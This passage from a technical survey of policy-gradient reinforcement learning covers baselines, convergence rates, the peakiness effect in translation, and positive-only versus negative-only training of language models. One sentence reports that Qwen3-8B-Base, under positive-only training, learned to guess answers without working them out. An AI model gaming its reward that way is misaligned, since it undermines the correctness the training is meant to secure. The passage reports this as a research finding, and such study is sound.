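The guarantee holds only if the baseline is the true expected reward, not an estimate. If the rewards are noisy, the learning rate must also shrink in proportion to the sampled action's probability and to the true difference between its reward and J. Even then, convergence can be slow. In one simulation with 20 actions, the policy began with a probability of 0.88 on the second-best action, which was worth 0.95, while the best was worth 0.97. The policy needed about eight million updates to move away from the second-best action.

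### Plain REINFORCE converges without a baseline

The strongest reason to doubt that a missing baseline matters is that plain softmax REINFORCE does not need one. Its updates are unbiased, and researchers have proved that it eventually finds the best action in a bandit problem. Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits*, gave a proof for a constant learning rate. They assumed that

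- there are K actions, each with its own logit, and one situation;
- the policy draws one action per update from its current probabilities;
- rewards lie between −R and R, and no two actions have the same mean reward;
- the learning rate is Δ²/(40K^(3/2)R³), where Δ is the smallest difference between any two mean rewards.

The probability of the best action then converges to 1, except on a set of runs with probability zero. After t updates, the expected shortfall in reward is at most C/t for some constant C.

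The permitted learning rate is tiny when the rewards are far from zero. For rewards of 11 and 10, it is about 0.0000066, roughly 1,500 times smaller than the 0.01 in the example. Mei and colleagues showed that with a baseline, two of the three factors of R depend only on the size of the rewards after the baseline is subtracted. A baseline of 10.5 reduces that size from 11 to 0.5, so the permitted learning rate becomes 484 times as large.

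*Small steps no more* (2025), which Mei and others presented in 2024, later proved that any constant learning rate works, though the proof still requires bounded rewards and no ties. It relies on the factor 1 − π(a) in the softmax update. Because of this factor, even if the policy sampled a single action forever, the total probability of the other actions could fall no faster than 1/t, the same boundary that a value baseline restores for the natural gradient. The policy must therefore keep sampling at least two actions. The proof then shows that the best action is among them and that the others lose probability to it.

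Later work has relaxed the conditions further. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* extends the result to some policies that compute their logits from shared features. In *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, Lattimore (2026) allows several actions to tie for best and, for a small enough learning rate, bounds the total reward lost. None of these results covers a large neural network that generates a long sequence of tokens.

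### How long convergence takes

These guarantees are of little use for predicting where a run of a few thousand updates will end. The constant C in the 2023 result depends on the lowest probability that the best action reaches during a run. If early samples push that probability close to zero, C becomes very large. Mei and colleagues also proved that in some problems the policy makes almost no progress for a time inversely proportional to the best action's starting probability.

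Larger steps lengthen the delay. Suppose a policy with two actions has sampled only one of them for t updates, always with weight w. For large t, the other action's probability is about 1/(2ηwt), and the chance that the policy samples the same action for the next t updates as well is about 2^(−1/(2ηw)). This chance is 3% if ηw is 0.1 and 71% if ηw is 1, and it is the same for each further doubling of the run. The policy will eventually sample the other action, but with ηw at 1 this could take longer than any practical training run.

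The simulations in *Small steps no more* are consistent with this. The policy chose among four actions with mean rewards between −0.4 and 0.2, in ten runs of a million updates at each learning rate. At rates of 1 and 10, every run converged quickly. At the end of training, one of the ten runs at a rate of 100 was still far from the best reward, as were three of the ten at 1,000. The runs that did converge got much closer to the best reward at the higher rates, so a large learning rate speeds up successful runs but leaves unsuccessful ones stuck for longer.

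In *Does Stochastic Gradient really succeed for Bandits?*, Baudry, Johnson and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of this delay as regret, the total reward lost compared with always choosing the best action. For two actions with rewards between −1 and 1, they found that regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of updates T if the learning rate η is slightly below Δ, the difference between the mean rewards. If η is above Δ, regret on some problems grows roughly like T^(1 − Δ/η), which is √T when η is twice Δ.

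They then simulated 10,000 runs of 20,000 updates. Both actions gave a reward of +1 or −1, with a mean of 0.1 for one and 0 for the other. A run counted as failed if it had lost more reward than a policy that always chose the two actions with equal probability.

| Learning rate | Failed after 5,000 updates | Failed after 20,000 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Δ/2 | 0.7% | 0.06% |
| Δ | 2.3% | 0.5% |
| 2Δ | 7.6% | 3.6% |
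| 5Δ | 19.9% | 15.5% |

At the lowest rate, nearly all the runs that had failed by 5,000 updates had recovered by 20,000. At the highest, most had not.

The threshold shows how the reward's zero point affects a finite run. Dividing rewards of 11 and 10 by 11 fits them into the range from −1 to 1, and multiplying the learning rate by 11 keeps every update the same. The difference between the rewards becomes 0.091 and the learning rate becomes 0.11, just above the threshold. Subtracting 10.5 from the original rewards instead gives +0.5 and −0.5, which need no rescaling. The difference is then 1 and the learning rate stays at 0.01, one hundredth of the threshold.

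More actions require a smaller learning rate. Baudry and colleagues conjectured a threshold of 2Δ/K for K actions. Jia and Ouyang (2026), in *Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits*, have since proved logarithmic regret for learning rates below a limit that scales the same way, assuming only that a single action is best. Small differences between good actions also require a smaller learning rate. Lattimore (2026), in *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, studied a continuous-time version of the algorithm with two nearly equal actions and many bad ones. Unless the learning rate is about Δ² or less, the policy effectively picks one of the two good actions at random and may stay with it for a very long time. If the two differ by 0.01, this limit is on the order of 0.0001.

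A baseline does not always help. In an experiment by Mei and colleagues with ten actions, where the best action started at a probability of 0.02 or 0.03, subtracting the average of past rewards slowed learning. They attributed this to the dominant action, which the policy sampled most of the time. The average came to equal that action's reward, so the best action received only a small positive weight when it was sampled. Since the baseline leaves the expected update unchanged, the noise must also have played a part. Noise tends to raise the mean probability of a rare action because the softmax is curved, and removing the noise removes that increase.

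### When the baseline is too high

If the baseline is above every reward, all the weights are negative, and each update makes the sampled action less likely. This makes early lock-in unlikely, but it can also stop the policy from settling on a good action. For the natural gradient with two actions, Chung and colleagues proved that if the baseline is at least 1 above the smallest-variance value, the logit of the better action at some point exceeds any given level, but they could not prove that it stays there. In their three-action simulations starting from a uniform policy, the policy identified the best action in every run with the high baseline, but the rewards fluctuated more than with the smallest-variance baseline.

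A negative weight also redistributes probability among the actions that the model did not sample. With weight −w, the softmax update raises the logit of each unsampled action b by ηwπ(b), so the logit of the most likely unsampled action rises the most.

Suppose four actions have probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.06 and 0.04, and ηw = 0.1. The table shows the result of one negative update for each action the model could have sampled.

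| Action | π before | π after penalising C | π after penalising A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.700 | 0.715 | 0.690 |
| B | 0.200 | 0.194 | 0.207 |
| C | 0.060 | 0.052 | 0.061 |
| D | 0.040 | 0.038 | 0.041 |

Penalising C, a rare action, makes A more likely and both B and D less likely. A gains 0.015, almost twice as much as C loses, and the rest of that gain comes from B and D, which were not sampled. When A is sampled and penalised, all three alternatives gain, but B gains 77% of the probability that A loses, more than the two-thirds share it held among the alternatives before the update.

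For small steps, the change in the probability of an unsampled action b is approximately

ηwπ(b) · (π(a) + π(b) − Σ_c π(c)²)

An unsampled action gains probability only if its probability plus that of the penalised action exceeds the sum of the squared probabilities of all actions. When one action has a probability above about 0.618, no two of the other actions can meet this condition. A small penalty on any of those other actions then raises only the most likely action's probability and lowers all the rest.

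If every sample has the same negative weight, these gains do not bias the average update, because the model samples the favourite most often and so the favourite also receives the most direct penalties. But when the baseline lies between the rewards, as GRPO's group average does, the favourite may have a positive weight while rarer actions have negative ones. Then each penalty on a rare mistake also strengthens the favourite, even at the expense of rare alternatives that would have earned the same reward.

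## Constant and positive-only rewards in text generation

A translation system or chatbot chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every step, and it starts training from a pretrained policy that already strongly favours some of them. In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) tested whether rewards cause such a system to improve. They trained a translation system once with a meaningful reward and once with a constant reward of 1, and its translations improved equally in both runs.

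### The peakiness effect

Choshen and colleagues expected REINFORCE to concentrate a pretrained policy's probability on fewer tokens regardless of the reward, which they called the peakiness effect. In any one context (a source sentence plus the words translated so far), training samples only a few tokens, most of which are already likely under the policy. If these tokens all receive positive rewards, their probabilities should rise at first, even when a less likely token would be better.

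To test it, they drew 10,000 next-token distributions from a pretrained German-to-English network with a vocabulary of 30,715 tokens and gave each token its own logit. They then applied one REINFORCE step to each distribution, with a reward of 1 for every token. The step raised the probability of the most likely token far more often than it lowered it, as it did the combined probability of the ten most likely tokens. Both probabilities also rose on average, and mean entropy fell from 2.9 to 2.85.

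Choshen and colleagues noted that the expected update under a constant reward is zero. That zero applies to the logits, and sampling noise can still lower average entropy through its second-order effect. Suppose the likeliest token has a probability of 0.4 and 41 others share the remaining 0.6 equally, which gives an entropy of 2.90. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step has these effects:

| Token drawn | Chance | Change in entropy |
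|---|---|---|
| The likeliest | 0.4 | −0.0495 |
| Any other | 0.6 | +0.0322 |
| Weighted average | | −0.0005 |

This average fall is about a hundred times smaller than in the experiment. In this example, it would reach 0.05 at a learning rate of 1, ten times the rate Choshen and colleagues reported for their simulations.

An adaptive optimiser could also produce a fall of this size. Adam, the optimiser used in the full translation runs, divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's size. On the first step, this moves every logit by the same amount, up for the drawn token and down for all the others. A rare token then gets no larger push than a common one, so the frequency argument becomes valid and common tokens gain on average. In the example, one such step at a learning rate of 0.1 would lower mean entropy by about 0.06. The bias should weaken later in a run,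 when the running estimate depends little on the latest sample.

Choshen and colleagues reasoned that if one step concentrates the policy, the next will concentrate it further. This doesn't follow for plain gradient steps, because the second-order effect changes sign once a policy is skewed enough.

They also ran longer simulations with a reward of 2 for one target token, 1 for the other nine of the ten tokens that were most likely at the start, and 0 for everything else. Entropy fell from 3 to about 0.001 in 100,000 steps. The target became the most likely token in that time only if it had started in second place. The reward caused some of this concentration of probability. As long as the policy's expected reward is below 1, a token with a reward of 1 is better than average, so its logit rises on average as well as in individual updates.

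### Translation with a constant reward

For the full translation runs, Choshen and colleagues based the reward on BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for the overlap between a translation and a human reference. Training lowered the mean entropy of the network's next-token distributions from 3.45 to 2.82 and raised its BLEU score on test sentences from 30.31 to 30.73. Repeating the run with a constant reward of 1 raised the score to 30.72. When they instead subtracted a constant from the reward to centre it on zero, the network did not learn.

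A constant reward carries no information about translation quality, so the gain of 0.41 points in that run must have another source. Choshen and colleagues suspected that training had concentrated probability on tokens that were already likely. Yet a system that always outputs its most likely token produces the same translation whether that token has a probability of 0.5 or 0.9. The score can change only if some tokens change rank or if the system compares the probabilities of whole sentences, as many translation systems do. The researchers found that the network ranked the reference token first slightly more often after training, and the pattern was similar under the constant reward.

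Early stopping may also have helped. Training ended after ten evaluations in a row without a better score on a separate set of sentences. Stopping then can preserve a small chance improvement and hide the damage further training would do.

### Concentration without better translations

Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, repeated the comparison in two settings. In one, the network had already trained on IWSLT14, the same collection of texts they used for reinforcement learning. In the other, it had trained on WMT15 and had to adapt to IWSLT14. The table shows the adaptation results. Its middle columns give the absolute change in the average probability of the network's most likely token and of the reference token.

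| Training | Likeliest token | Reference token | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 20.35 |
| Constant reward | +0.521 | −0.123 | 20.35 |
| BLEU reward | +0.400 | +0.095 | 22.62 |
| BLEU reward with average baseline | +0.428 | +0.103 | 24.53 |
| Minimum risk training | +0.482 | +0.126 | 27.08 |

The constant reward concentrated the policy more than any other method in the table, but on the wrong tokens. Minimum risk training, which compares five sampled translations of a sentence, concentrated the policy almost as much and gained 6.7 points. Concentration therefore can't explain the gains in this setting.

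Kiegeland and Kreutzer wrote that scores deteriorated under the constant reward, but the score in their table equals the starting score in all three runs. This is probably because they evaluated the best version from each run, and no later version beat the starting network. With a learning rate ten times lower, training with the constant reward raised the score by 0.09 points.

Several differences between the experiments could explain why only Choshen and colleagues saw a clear gain from a constant reward:

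| | Choshen and colleagues | Kiegeland and Kreutzer, same texts | Kiegeland and Kreutzer, adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining texts | WMT15 | IWSLT14 | WMT15 |
| Reinforcement learning texts | WMT15 | IWSLT14 | IWSLT14 |
| Embedding size | 512 | 256 | 128 |
| Learning rate | 0.005 | 0.00001 | 0.0001 |
| BLEU gain, constant reward | 0.41 | 0.01 | 0 |

The similarity between the pretraining text and the text used for reinforcement learning probably matters most. Choshen and colleagues' network already ranked the reference token first in about two-thirds of contexts, so raising the probability of its top-ranked tokens usually reinforced a correct choice. In the adaptation runs, the network had learned its rankings from a different kind of text, and its top-ranked tokens were wrong more often.

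The same-text runs of Kiegeland and Kreutzer are closer to the original experiment, but their learning rate was nominally 500 times lower. The constant reward raised the probability of the most likely token by only 1%, so these runs provide little evidence about whether concentration helps. At the same learning rate, a BLEU reward raised that probability by 25%, even though BLEU rewards are below 1, so most of the concentration in that setting seems to have depended on differences between rewards.

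The two groups also got different results with baselines. Choshen and colleagues found that centring the reward stopped learning, while an average baseline added almost two points in the adaptation runs. Together, the experiments support a narrower claim than the original one, namely that a constant reward can concentrate a text-generating policy in practice, and that any benefit depends on whether its most probable outputs were already good.

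### Training only on successes

Language models are often trained with a reward similar to these all-positive ones, which is 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, with no baseline. Wrong answers then contribute nothing to the update. *DeepSeekMath* expresses rejection-sampling fine-tuning this way, since the model samples answers and trains only on the correct ones, as if they were worked examples. If the current policy generates new samples for each update, the method is REINFORCE without a baseline.

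Training only on successes is attractive partly because its objective is bounded, which helps keep training stable. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) point out in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* that repeated penalties on old samples, by contrast, can push the log-probability of a response down without limit.

Unlike a constant reward, a 0/1 reward favours correct answers over wrong ones. Correct answers earn more than the policy's average reward and wrong ones earn less, so on average correct answers become more probable and wrong ones less probable, although the method never penalises a wrong answer directly.

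However, all correct answers receive the same reward, so the sample determines which ones become more likely in a given update. Suppose answers A and B are correct, with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1, and a wrong answer C has the remaining 0.4. If the model samples a group of four rollouts, there is a 63% chance that the group contains A but not B. A small update on such a group raises the probability of A and lowers that of B, although both are correct. B still becomes more likely when averaged over all groups, because the groups that contain it raise its probability enough to outweigh these decreases.

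With unlimited samples from a fixed policy, this kind of training approaches the policy's own distribution restricted to correct answers (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2025, *NFT*). In the example, A would end at 0.83 and B at 0.17, still in a ratio of five to one. If a finite sample did not include B, the target distribution would give B zero probability.

### Positive-only and negative-only training

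The loss of alternative solutions shows up in pass@k, the proportion of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@256 also depends on solutions the model finds only occasionally. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) used both measures to compare two ways of training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems. Positive-only training gave correct answers a weight of +1 and ignored wrong ones, while negative-only training gave wrong answers a weight of −1 and ignored correct ones. The test sets included MATH and AIME 2025, which consist of competition problems.

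| Training | MATH pass@1 | MATH pass@256 | AIME pass@1 | AIME pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Positive-only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Negative-only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |

Positive-only training raised accuracy by 11 points on MATH but lowered pass@256 by almost 6, so the model could no longer solve some problems that it had occasionally solved before. Negative-only training raised accuracy slightly more, without that loss. The AIME pass@256 figures are less informative because the test has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. Entropy on the MATH test questions fell quickly under positive-only training, fell more gradually under GRPO, and stayed near its starting level under negative-only training.

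Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to the softmax update. Rewarding a correct token lowers the logits of all the others, including correct ones, whereas penalising a wrong token raises the logits of all the others. This is accurate for individual updates, but it can't be the whole explanation because the two methods have the same expected update.

Positive-only training gives a correct answer a weight of 1 and a wrong answer 0, while negative-only training gives them 0 and −1. The weights differ by exactly 1 for every answer, so negative-only training is equivalent to subtracting a baseline of 1 from a 0/1 reward, which does not change the average update. In the example with A, B and C, both methods change the three logits by 0.20η, 0.04η and −0.24η on average. The average updates are equal for one plain gradient step on fresh samples, provided that the loss does not weight answers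 by length or by the number of answers the method keeps.

The experiment is therefore close to a test of low and high baselines on a language model, and the results resemble the committal and non-committal behaviour that Chung and colleagues found in problems with few actions. Zhu and colleagues got their best overall results from a mixture that weighted correct answers by +0.1 and wrong ones by −1. This weighting is equivalent, up to scale, to a 0/1 reward with a baseline of about 0.91. On MATH, the mixture reached 76.6% at pass@1 and 96.7% at pass@256.

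The difference between positive-only and negative-only training must then come from sampling noise or from updates that aren't plain gradient steps on fresh samples. Noise matters most on problems the model has nearly mastered. If it answers a question correctly 95% of the time, positive-only training acts on 95% of the rollouts and negative-only training on 5%. Once every answer is correct, negative-only training stops, while positive-only training continues with a constant reward and the policy can drift from one correct solution to another. The runs also split each batch into several clipped updates, so the later updates used samples from a slightly older policy.

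### Results on other models

The advantage of negative-only training depends on the model. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Zhan et al., 2025) repeated the comparison on three models and added DAPO, a variant of GRPO that uses both correct and wrong answers. On a model from the same Qwen2.5 mathematics family, negative-only training matched DAPO at pass@32. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, training on only correct or only wrong answers damaged the model's reasoning.

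With positive-only training, Qwen3-8B-Base's reward dropped sharply before recovering, as the model learned to guess answers without working them out. Its reward fluctuated without steadily improving under negative-only training, and it eventually produced garbled text. Zhu and colleagues had also seen performance decline after hundreds of negative-only updates. In a simulation with 50 tokens, *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) found that a penalty on an already concentrated policy makes its most likely token even more likely, whether or not that token is correct, which limits how much the penalty can increase diversity.

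Tang and colleagues measured repetition as the share of short word sequences in new answers that had already appeared in earlier correct ones. This share was highest with positive-only training and lowest with negative-only training. However, a positive weight does not always narrow the policy. Entropy rose when the researchers increased the weights of improbable tokens in correct answers, and fell faster when they increased the weights of probable ones. Positive-only training narrows a policy because most of the tokens it reinforces are already likely.

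On open-ended questions, *EAPO* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for Qwen3-8B. On one test set, a language-model judge scored answers 0.783 after positive-only training and 0.544 after negative-only training, but the positive-only answers overlapped less with the reference answers. *EAPO* interprets the lower overlap as a narrower range of answers, although it is only indirect evidence of this.

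Positive-only training can do nearly as well as GRPO if the goal is accuracy on a single attempt. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested rejection sampling in its basic form (RAFT) and with importance ratios and clipping (RAFT++). The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks. REINFORCE here uses weights of +1 and −1.

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
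|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| REINFORCE | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |

RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO for about the first 100 iterations. Its entropy fell more quickly, its progress then slowed, and GRPO overtook it. Raising the upper clipping limit, which let the probabilities of sampled tokens rise further, kept entropy steadier on the Llama model and improved the later results. This supports the paper's explanation that the loss of variety caused the slowdown, although the looser clipping also changed the updates in other ways.

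Xiong and colleagues viewed penalties less favourably than Zhu and colleagues did. On the Llama model, REINFORCE improved markedly when they removed the questions on which all four sampled answers were wrong. Penalties on such a question help only if some of the model's other likely answers are correct.

### Which successes the model samples

*Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training* (Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata, 2026) directly tests the influence of sampling by keeping the correctness filter and changing how the model generates its answers. The experiment used Qwen3-4B on programming problems that it had solved at most twice in 64 attempts. The ordinary training data consisted of correct solutions from independent samples. For the alternative, the model first listed several approaches to each problem and then wrote a solution for each approach.

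| Training data | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 3.6 | 21.9 |
| Correct, 4 independent samples | 0.7 | 4.9 | 19.8 |
| Correct, 64 independent samples | 1.0 | 6.3 | 21.5 |
| Correct, 4 listed approaches | 4.1 | 14.3 | 30.2 |
| Incorrect, 4 listed approaches | 3.3 | 12.5 | 29.1 |

Training on four varied attempts per problem produced a better model than training on 64 independent ones. The varied attempts included more correct solutions than an equal number of independent ones, but this doesn't fully explain the gain, because training on only the incorrect varied solutions still beat training on correct independent ones. Which answers the model samples can therefore matter more than whether incorrect ones are filtered out. These runs used supervised fine-tuning on a fixed set of answers, so they don't measure how a policy changes when it keeps sampling from itself.

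Pass@k can miss a loss of variety among correct answers, because it counts a problem as solved whether the model can produce one correct solution or ten. *What pass@k Cannot Measure* (2026) found that a GRPO-trained model's correct solutions were 15% less varied in wording than those of a comparison model. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the GRPO-trained model was clearly better only at pass@1, and neither model was consistently better at pass@8 or pass@32.

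## Why the more frequent of two equally rewarded actions gains more

If two actions earn the same above-average reward, the expected softmax update raises the logit of the more common one by more, even when the gradient is exact. The reward determines which actions gain, and their current frequencies determine which of two equally rewarded actions gains more. Under a constant reward, the expected update is zero for every action, however common or rare. This effect therefore requires rewards to differ, unlike the effects of a missing baseline.

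### A common and a rare correct answer

Suppose again that answers A and B are correct, with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1, and that a wrong answer C has the remaining 0.4. Correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, so J is 0.6. The expected logit changes, ηπ(a)(r(a) − J), are

A: η · 0.5 · (1 − 0.6) = +0.20η

B: η · 0.1 · (1 − 0.6) = +0.04η

C: η · 0.4 · (0 − 0.6) = −0.24η

The gap between the logits of A and B widens by 0.16η, although both answers earn the same reward.

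If C earned 1 too, samples of C would lower A's logit by 0.20η on average and B's by 0.04η, which would cancel both gains. Because C earns nothing, those decreases don't happen, and A gains five times as much as B because the decrease it avoids is five times as large.

For any two actions A and B with the same reward r, the gap between their logits changes on average by η(r − J)(π(A) − π(B)), where η is the learning rate, J is the policy's expected reward, and π gives each action's probability. When r is below J, the sign reverses, so the logit of the most common of several equally bad actions falls the most, and their probabilities move closer together.

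In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) proved that when two actions are tied for best, the ratio of the initially more probable action's probability to the other's keeps growing. Their proof covers exact gradient ascent in infinitely small steps, for a model that mixes several fixed policies and learns softmax weights for them, which is mathematically the same as choosing among actions.

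In the three-answer example, the probability of the favoured answer, A, eventually approaches 1. With small steps, exp(−θ_B) − exp(−θ_A) stays constant because both terms fall at the same rate. This limits how high B's logit can rise but not A's. C's probability can approach 0 only if A's logit grows without limit, which drives B's probability to 0 as well. This is compatible with the convergence proof by Mei and colleagues for the exact gradient. When several actions tie for best, the proof tracks their total probability, and a policy can reach the best possible reward however it divides that total among them.

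### The same example with the natural gradient

The exact natural policy gradient multiplies the probabilities of A and B by the same factor because they have the same advantage, so their ratio stays at five to one. The table compares the two methods when C has fallen to the same probability under both.

| C | A, plain gradient | B, plain gradient | A, natural gradient | B, natural gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
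| 0.400 | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.500 | 0.100 |
| 0.139 | 0.775 | 0.086 | 0.717 | 0.143 |
| 0.039 | 0.908 | 0.053 | 0.801 | 0.160 |
| 0.010 | 0.961 | 0.029 | 0.825 | 0.165 |

With the plain gradient, B's probability rises briefly to about 0.101 and then falls. By the time the policy is 99% correct, B has lost more than two-thirds of its original probability despite being a correct answer.

Müller and Cayci (2024) proved in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* that the continuous-time natural gradient converges to the optimal policy closest to the starting one, as measured by a distance based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. In the example, that policy gives A a probability of 0.83 and B a probability of 0.17.

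Both methods maximise the same expected reward, so the widening ratio must come from how the plain gradient changes the probabilities through the softmax. *LAD* (2026) instead argues that maximising expected reward itself suppresses viable alternatives. Shifting probability from B to A leaves expected reward unchanged, so the objective permits the loss of B but doesn't require it.

*Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) compares the softmax policy gradient with replicator dynamics, a model from evolutionary game theory in which a strategy's share grows in proportion to that share times its payoff advantage. The softmax gradient differs only by an extra factor of π(a), which slows the recovery of rare actions. In a coin-matching game whose opponent switched sides after 40% of the rounds, the softmax policy was slow to return to the action it had abandoned. The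 paper's remedy is to adjust the logits directly, skipping the gradient through the softmax.

The natural gradient preserves the ratio between the two actions' probabilities only when the updates are exact. With sampled updates, the policy can get stuck on one action more easily than it does with plain REINFORCE.

### Correct answers missing from the group

Rare answers have a second disadvantage when groups are finite. In GRPO the advantages in a group sum to zero, so with independent logits and no clipping, the logit of an answer absent from the group doesn't change. Its probability can still fall. Suppose a group contains A and C but not B, and the update raises A's logit by 0.1 and lowers C's by 0.1. The total probability of a correct answer rises from 0.600 to 0.643, but B's probability falls from 0.100 to 0.099. It falls because A was more probable than C, so A gained more probability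 than C lost.

Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculated how often an update misses a rare correct answer. GRPO learns from a group only if it contains both correct and wrong answers. Let μ be the total probability of a correct answer, τ the probability of the rare one and G the group size. The probability that a group is mixed but lacks the rare answer is

(1 − τ)^G − (μ − τ)^G − (1 − μ)^G

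If B has probability τ = 0.1 and all correct actions together have probability μ = 0.6, the probability that a group causes an update but doesn't include B is 40% for groups of two, 57% for four, 43% for eight and 3% for 32. It is lower for small groups because they are often all correct or all wrong and so cause no update, and for large groups because they usually include B.

The researchers then simulated a policy with 128,000 actions, of which 10,000 were correct. The total probability of a correct action rose at every group size, but at intermediate sizes it became concentrated on far fewer correct actions. With 131,072 samples per update, hardly any correct action lost probability. That measure counts only actions that fall below their starting probability, so it would not show a common action gaining more than a rare one when both rise.

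If the correct answers start out equally likely, the exact gradient keeps them equally likely, so any difference between them must come from sampling. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, observed this in a simulation with three correct outputs, where GRPO concentrated on an arbitrary one of them. They argue that an answer whose probability is far below 1/G cannot recover, because the model almost never samples it. That claim is too strong for an indefinitely long run, since even rare answers eventually appear, but it is a reasonable approximation for language models, which are usually trained on each question only a few times.

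*Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (Gai, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) also separates two causes of lost variety. It analyses the best policy under a penalty for departing from the starting model. "Selection bias" means that a common correct answer is more likely to be sampled and rewarded. "Reinforcement bias" means that its probability also rises by a larger amount. The paper proves that this rise is proportional to the starting probability and so leaves the ratio between correct answers unchanged, which means that in this setting only selection bias can make one correct answer crowd out another.

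### Rank bias in theorem proving

In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck (2025) looked for this pattern in a model that writes mathematical proofs in Lean, a language that lets a program check proofs completely. They trained DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT with GRPO on 9,600 theorems, with 32 attempts at each, and tested it on 200 others. The trained model did substantially better than the original with 1 to 16 attempts per theorem (pass@1 to pass@16), but worse with several hundred, up to 512.

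He and colleagues ranked the correct proofs sampled for the first 800 problems by their probability under the original model, then checked whether each was more probable after training. Training often raised the probability of the most likely correct proofs but almost never raised that of the least likely, a pattern they call rank bias.

The researchers suspect that the optimiser causes the bias towards common proofs, since GRPO's objective does not favour them. The factor π(a) in the softmax gradient is a plausible mechanism. However, any single long proof has a tiny probability, so the three-answer calculation probably applies better to families of similar proofs than to individual ones. The researchers found the same bias in a small network that chose among 128 actions, so it does not depend on long texts.

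One remedy, the unlikeliness reward, lowers the reward for common correct proofs. A correct proof earns about 0.75 if it is the most probable in its group, and the reward rises with rank to about 1 for the least probable. Wrong proofs still earn 0. The adjustment applies only to groups with both correct and wrong proofs, because the method skips all others.

Taking more optimisation steps on each batch also helped. Early steps push the most likely proofs to the clipping limit, so later steps act mainly on the rarer ones. The table lists how many training theorems each version solved. The KL penalty discourages departures from the original model.

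| Training | Passes over each batch | KL penalty | Theorems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 7,707 |
| GRPO | 1 | 0.02 | 7,860 |
| GRPO | 2 | 0.10 | 8,008 |
| GRPO | 3 | 0.10 | 8,006 |
| Unlikeliness reward | 1 | 0.10 | 8,023 |
| Unlikeliness reward | 2 | 0.10 | 8,065 |

The improved versions also used a stronger penalty, but a run with only that change just prevented the decline at large numbers of attempts. Training with the unlikeliness reward and two passes favoured rare proofs over common ones. Extra passes alone left common proofs with their advantage, but reinforced all correct proofs more strongly, including the rare ones. Each extra pass added about 70 seconds to a training step that had taken about 190 seconds, and training became unstable at four passes.

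### Reducing the weight of easy questions

F-GRPO multiplies every advantage in a group by (1 − s)^γ, where s is the share of the group's answers that are correct. With γ = 0.5, a group that is three-quarters correct gets half its usual weight, while one that is a quarter correct keeps 87%. Within a group, A and B are scaled by the same factor. The method slows learning on questions the model already answers well, where further updates mostly reinforce familiar solutions.

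Plyusov and colleagues tested it on Qwen2.5-7B and averaged the results over six mathematics benchmarks. They compared it with the unlikeliness reward and with differential smoothing, Gai and colleagues' remedy, which gives rarer correct answers a higher reward.

| Training | Group size | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 10.9 | 70.5 |
| GRPO | 2 | 36.2 | 75.0 |
| GRPO | 8 | 37.3 | 64.1 |
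| GRPO | 32 | 39.2 | 70.1 |
| GRPO, lower learning rate | 8 | 37.8 | 69.2 |
| Unlikeliness reward | 8 | 37.1 | 69.1 |
| Differential smoothing | 8 | 37.7 | 73.8 |
| F-GRPO | 8 | 38.6 | 70.3 |

At a group size of eight, F-GRPO raised pass@256 by 6.2 points over GRPO and also improved pass@1. It nearly matched GRPO with groups of 32 while generating a quarter as many answers. Pass@256 also rose in all eight other combinations of model and algorithm tested on mathematics.

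Much of this gain may come from smaller updates. The lower learning rate, which matched F-GRPO's average reduction in the advantages, recovered 5.1 of the 6.2 points. The choice of which questions to down-weight explains at most a modest part of the pass@256 improvement, though it may explain more of the pass@1 improvement.

### Whether concentration is a fault

Lochab and colleagues point out that a policy that always gives one correct answer earns the same maximum expected reward, J, as a policy that spreads its probability over all the correct answers. Pass@k on a given question is also the same for both, since with independent attempts it equals 1 − (1 − J)^k. If A's probability rises to 0.96 and B's falls to 0.03, the model solves that question more reliably than before at every k.

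The harm must therefore appear on other questions, where the favoured method fails and the neglected one would work. Suppose A and B are two methods, and A stops working on a new kind of problem. The plain-gradient policy in the last row of the earlier table would then succeed about 3% of the time and the natural-gradient policy about 17%, while an even split would succeed about half the time. Lochab and colleagues proved that an even split is the best protection when any of the correct answers might stop working.

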